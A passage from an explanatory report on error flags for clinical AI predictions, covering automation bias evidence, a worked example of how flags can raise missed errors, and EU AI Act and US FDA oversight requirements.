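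Another danger is that clinicians may check unflagged predictions less carefully when flags are rare. This would be a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the benefit of correct ones. The review also reports that radiologists can be misled when an AI fails to mark something, and a doctor looking at an unflagged error is in the same position.

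Displaying uncertainty may strengthen this effect. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed AI-drawn outlines on spinal scans. When they could see the AI's uncertainty, their trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their average review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. This helps when the outlines are right, but it leaves physicians less time and less reason to notice a wrong outline that has low uncertainty.

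Flags could also do harm overall if they lead doctors to check unflagged reports less carefully. In the earlier example, 10,000 reports contain 400 errors, and the detector flags 120 of those errors. Suppose that without the detector, doctors check every report quickly and catch half of the errors, missing 200. With it, they catch all 120 flagged errors but only glance at unflagged reports, catching 20% of the other 280 errors. They then miss 224 errors, 24 more than without the detector. The flags reduce the number of missed errors only if doctors still catch at least 29% of the unflagged ones.

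An unflagged prediction should not carry a green tick or the word "checked". Staff also need to know how many errors the detector misses. Random audits can estimate this number and show whether doctors still check unflagged predictions themselves.

### What EU and US law require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Medical software is high-risk mainly when it is a medical device, or part of one, that needs assessment by an outside body. As of late 2026, these duties don't yet apply to such devices.

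Outlier review would help people notice anomalies, and a log of flags would be useful evidence that someone is monitoring the system. These alone wouldn't satisfy Article 14. Its duty covers the whole system, so a doctor must also be able to question and override a prediction that has no flag. A second reader without the authority to change the grade would also do little to meet the requirement.

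In the US, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when making decisions about a patient. The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images.

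An outlier flag indicates that a recommendation may be unreliable, but it doesn't show the doctor what the recommendation is based on. A link from the predicted grade to the sentence that contains it would come much closer to meeting the condition, and the doctor would need one for every prediction. Review by a panel months later wouldn't meet the condition, because the professional who uses the recommendation has to be able to check it.

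If the software is a device, the Food and Drug Administration considers both its false positives and its false negatives when weighing its benefits against its risks, as Shashikumar and colleagues note. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) adds that regulators and professional bodies expect developers to describe a system's uncertainty and when it defers to a person. A developer who relies on outlier flags for safety would therefore do well to report how many errors the flags catch, how many they miss and what clinicians do when they see a flag.
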